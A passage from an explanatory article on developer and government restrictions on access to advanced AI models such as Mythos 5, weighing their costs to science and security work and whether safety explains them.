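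The restrictions still hold back a few kinds of work, some of it very valuable. At its launch, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, yet Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of the company's own drug-design work about tenfold. Life scientists can now apply for fuller access, but a small laboratory may find the vetting harder than a drug company does. Anthropic also said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools for security work. Glasswing had roughly 200 members then, at most about 0.1% of that number.

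These months are weak evidence about what a developer with a long lead would do. Anthropic and OpenAI were close competitors throughout, and each could expect to lose customers if it held back a general-purpose model for long. The June order showed that a government can end broad access within hours by sending one letter, even when the developer wants to sell.

The restrictions on cyber work will be easier to judge when an open model matches Mythos 5.2 at finding and exploiting flaws. Attackers could then use the open model, so keeping Mythos 5.2 from ordinary defenders would barely hinder them, and safety alone would be a poor explanation for the restrictions.
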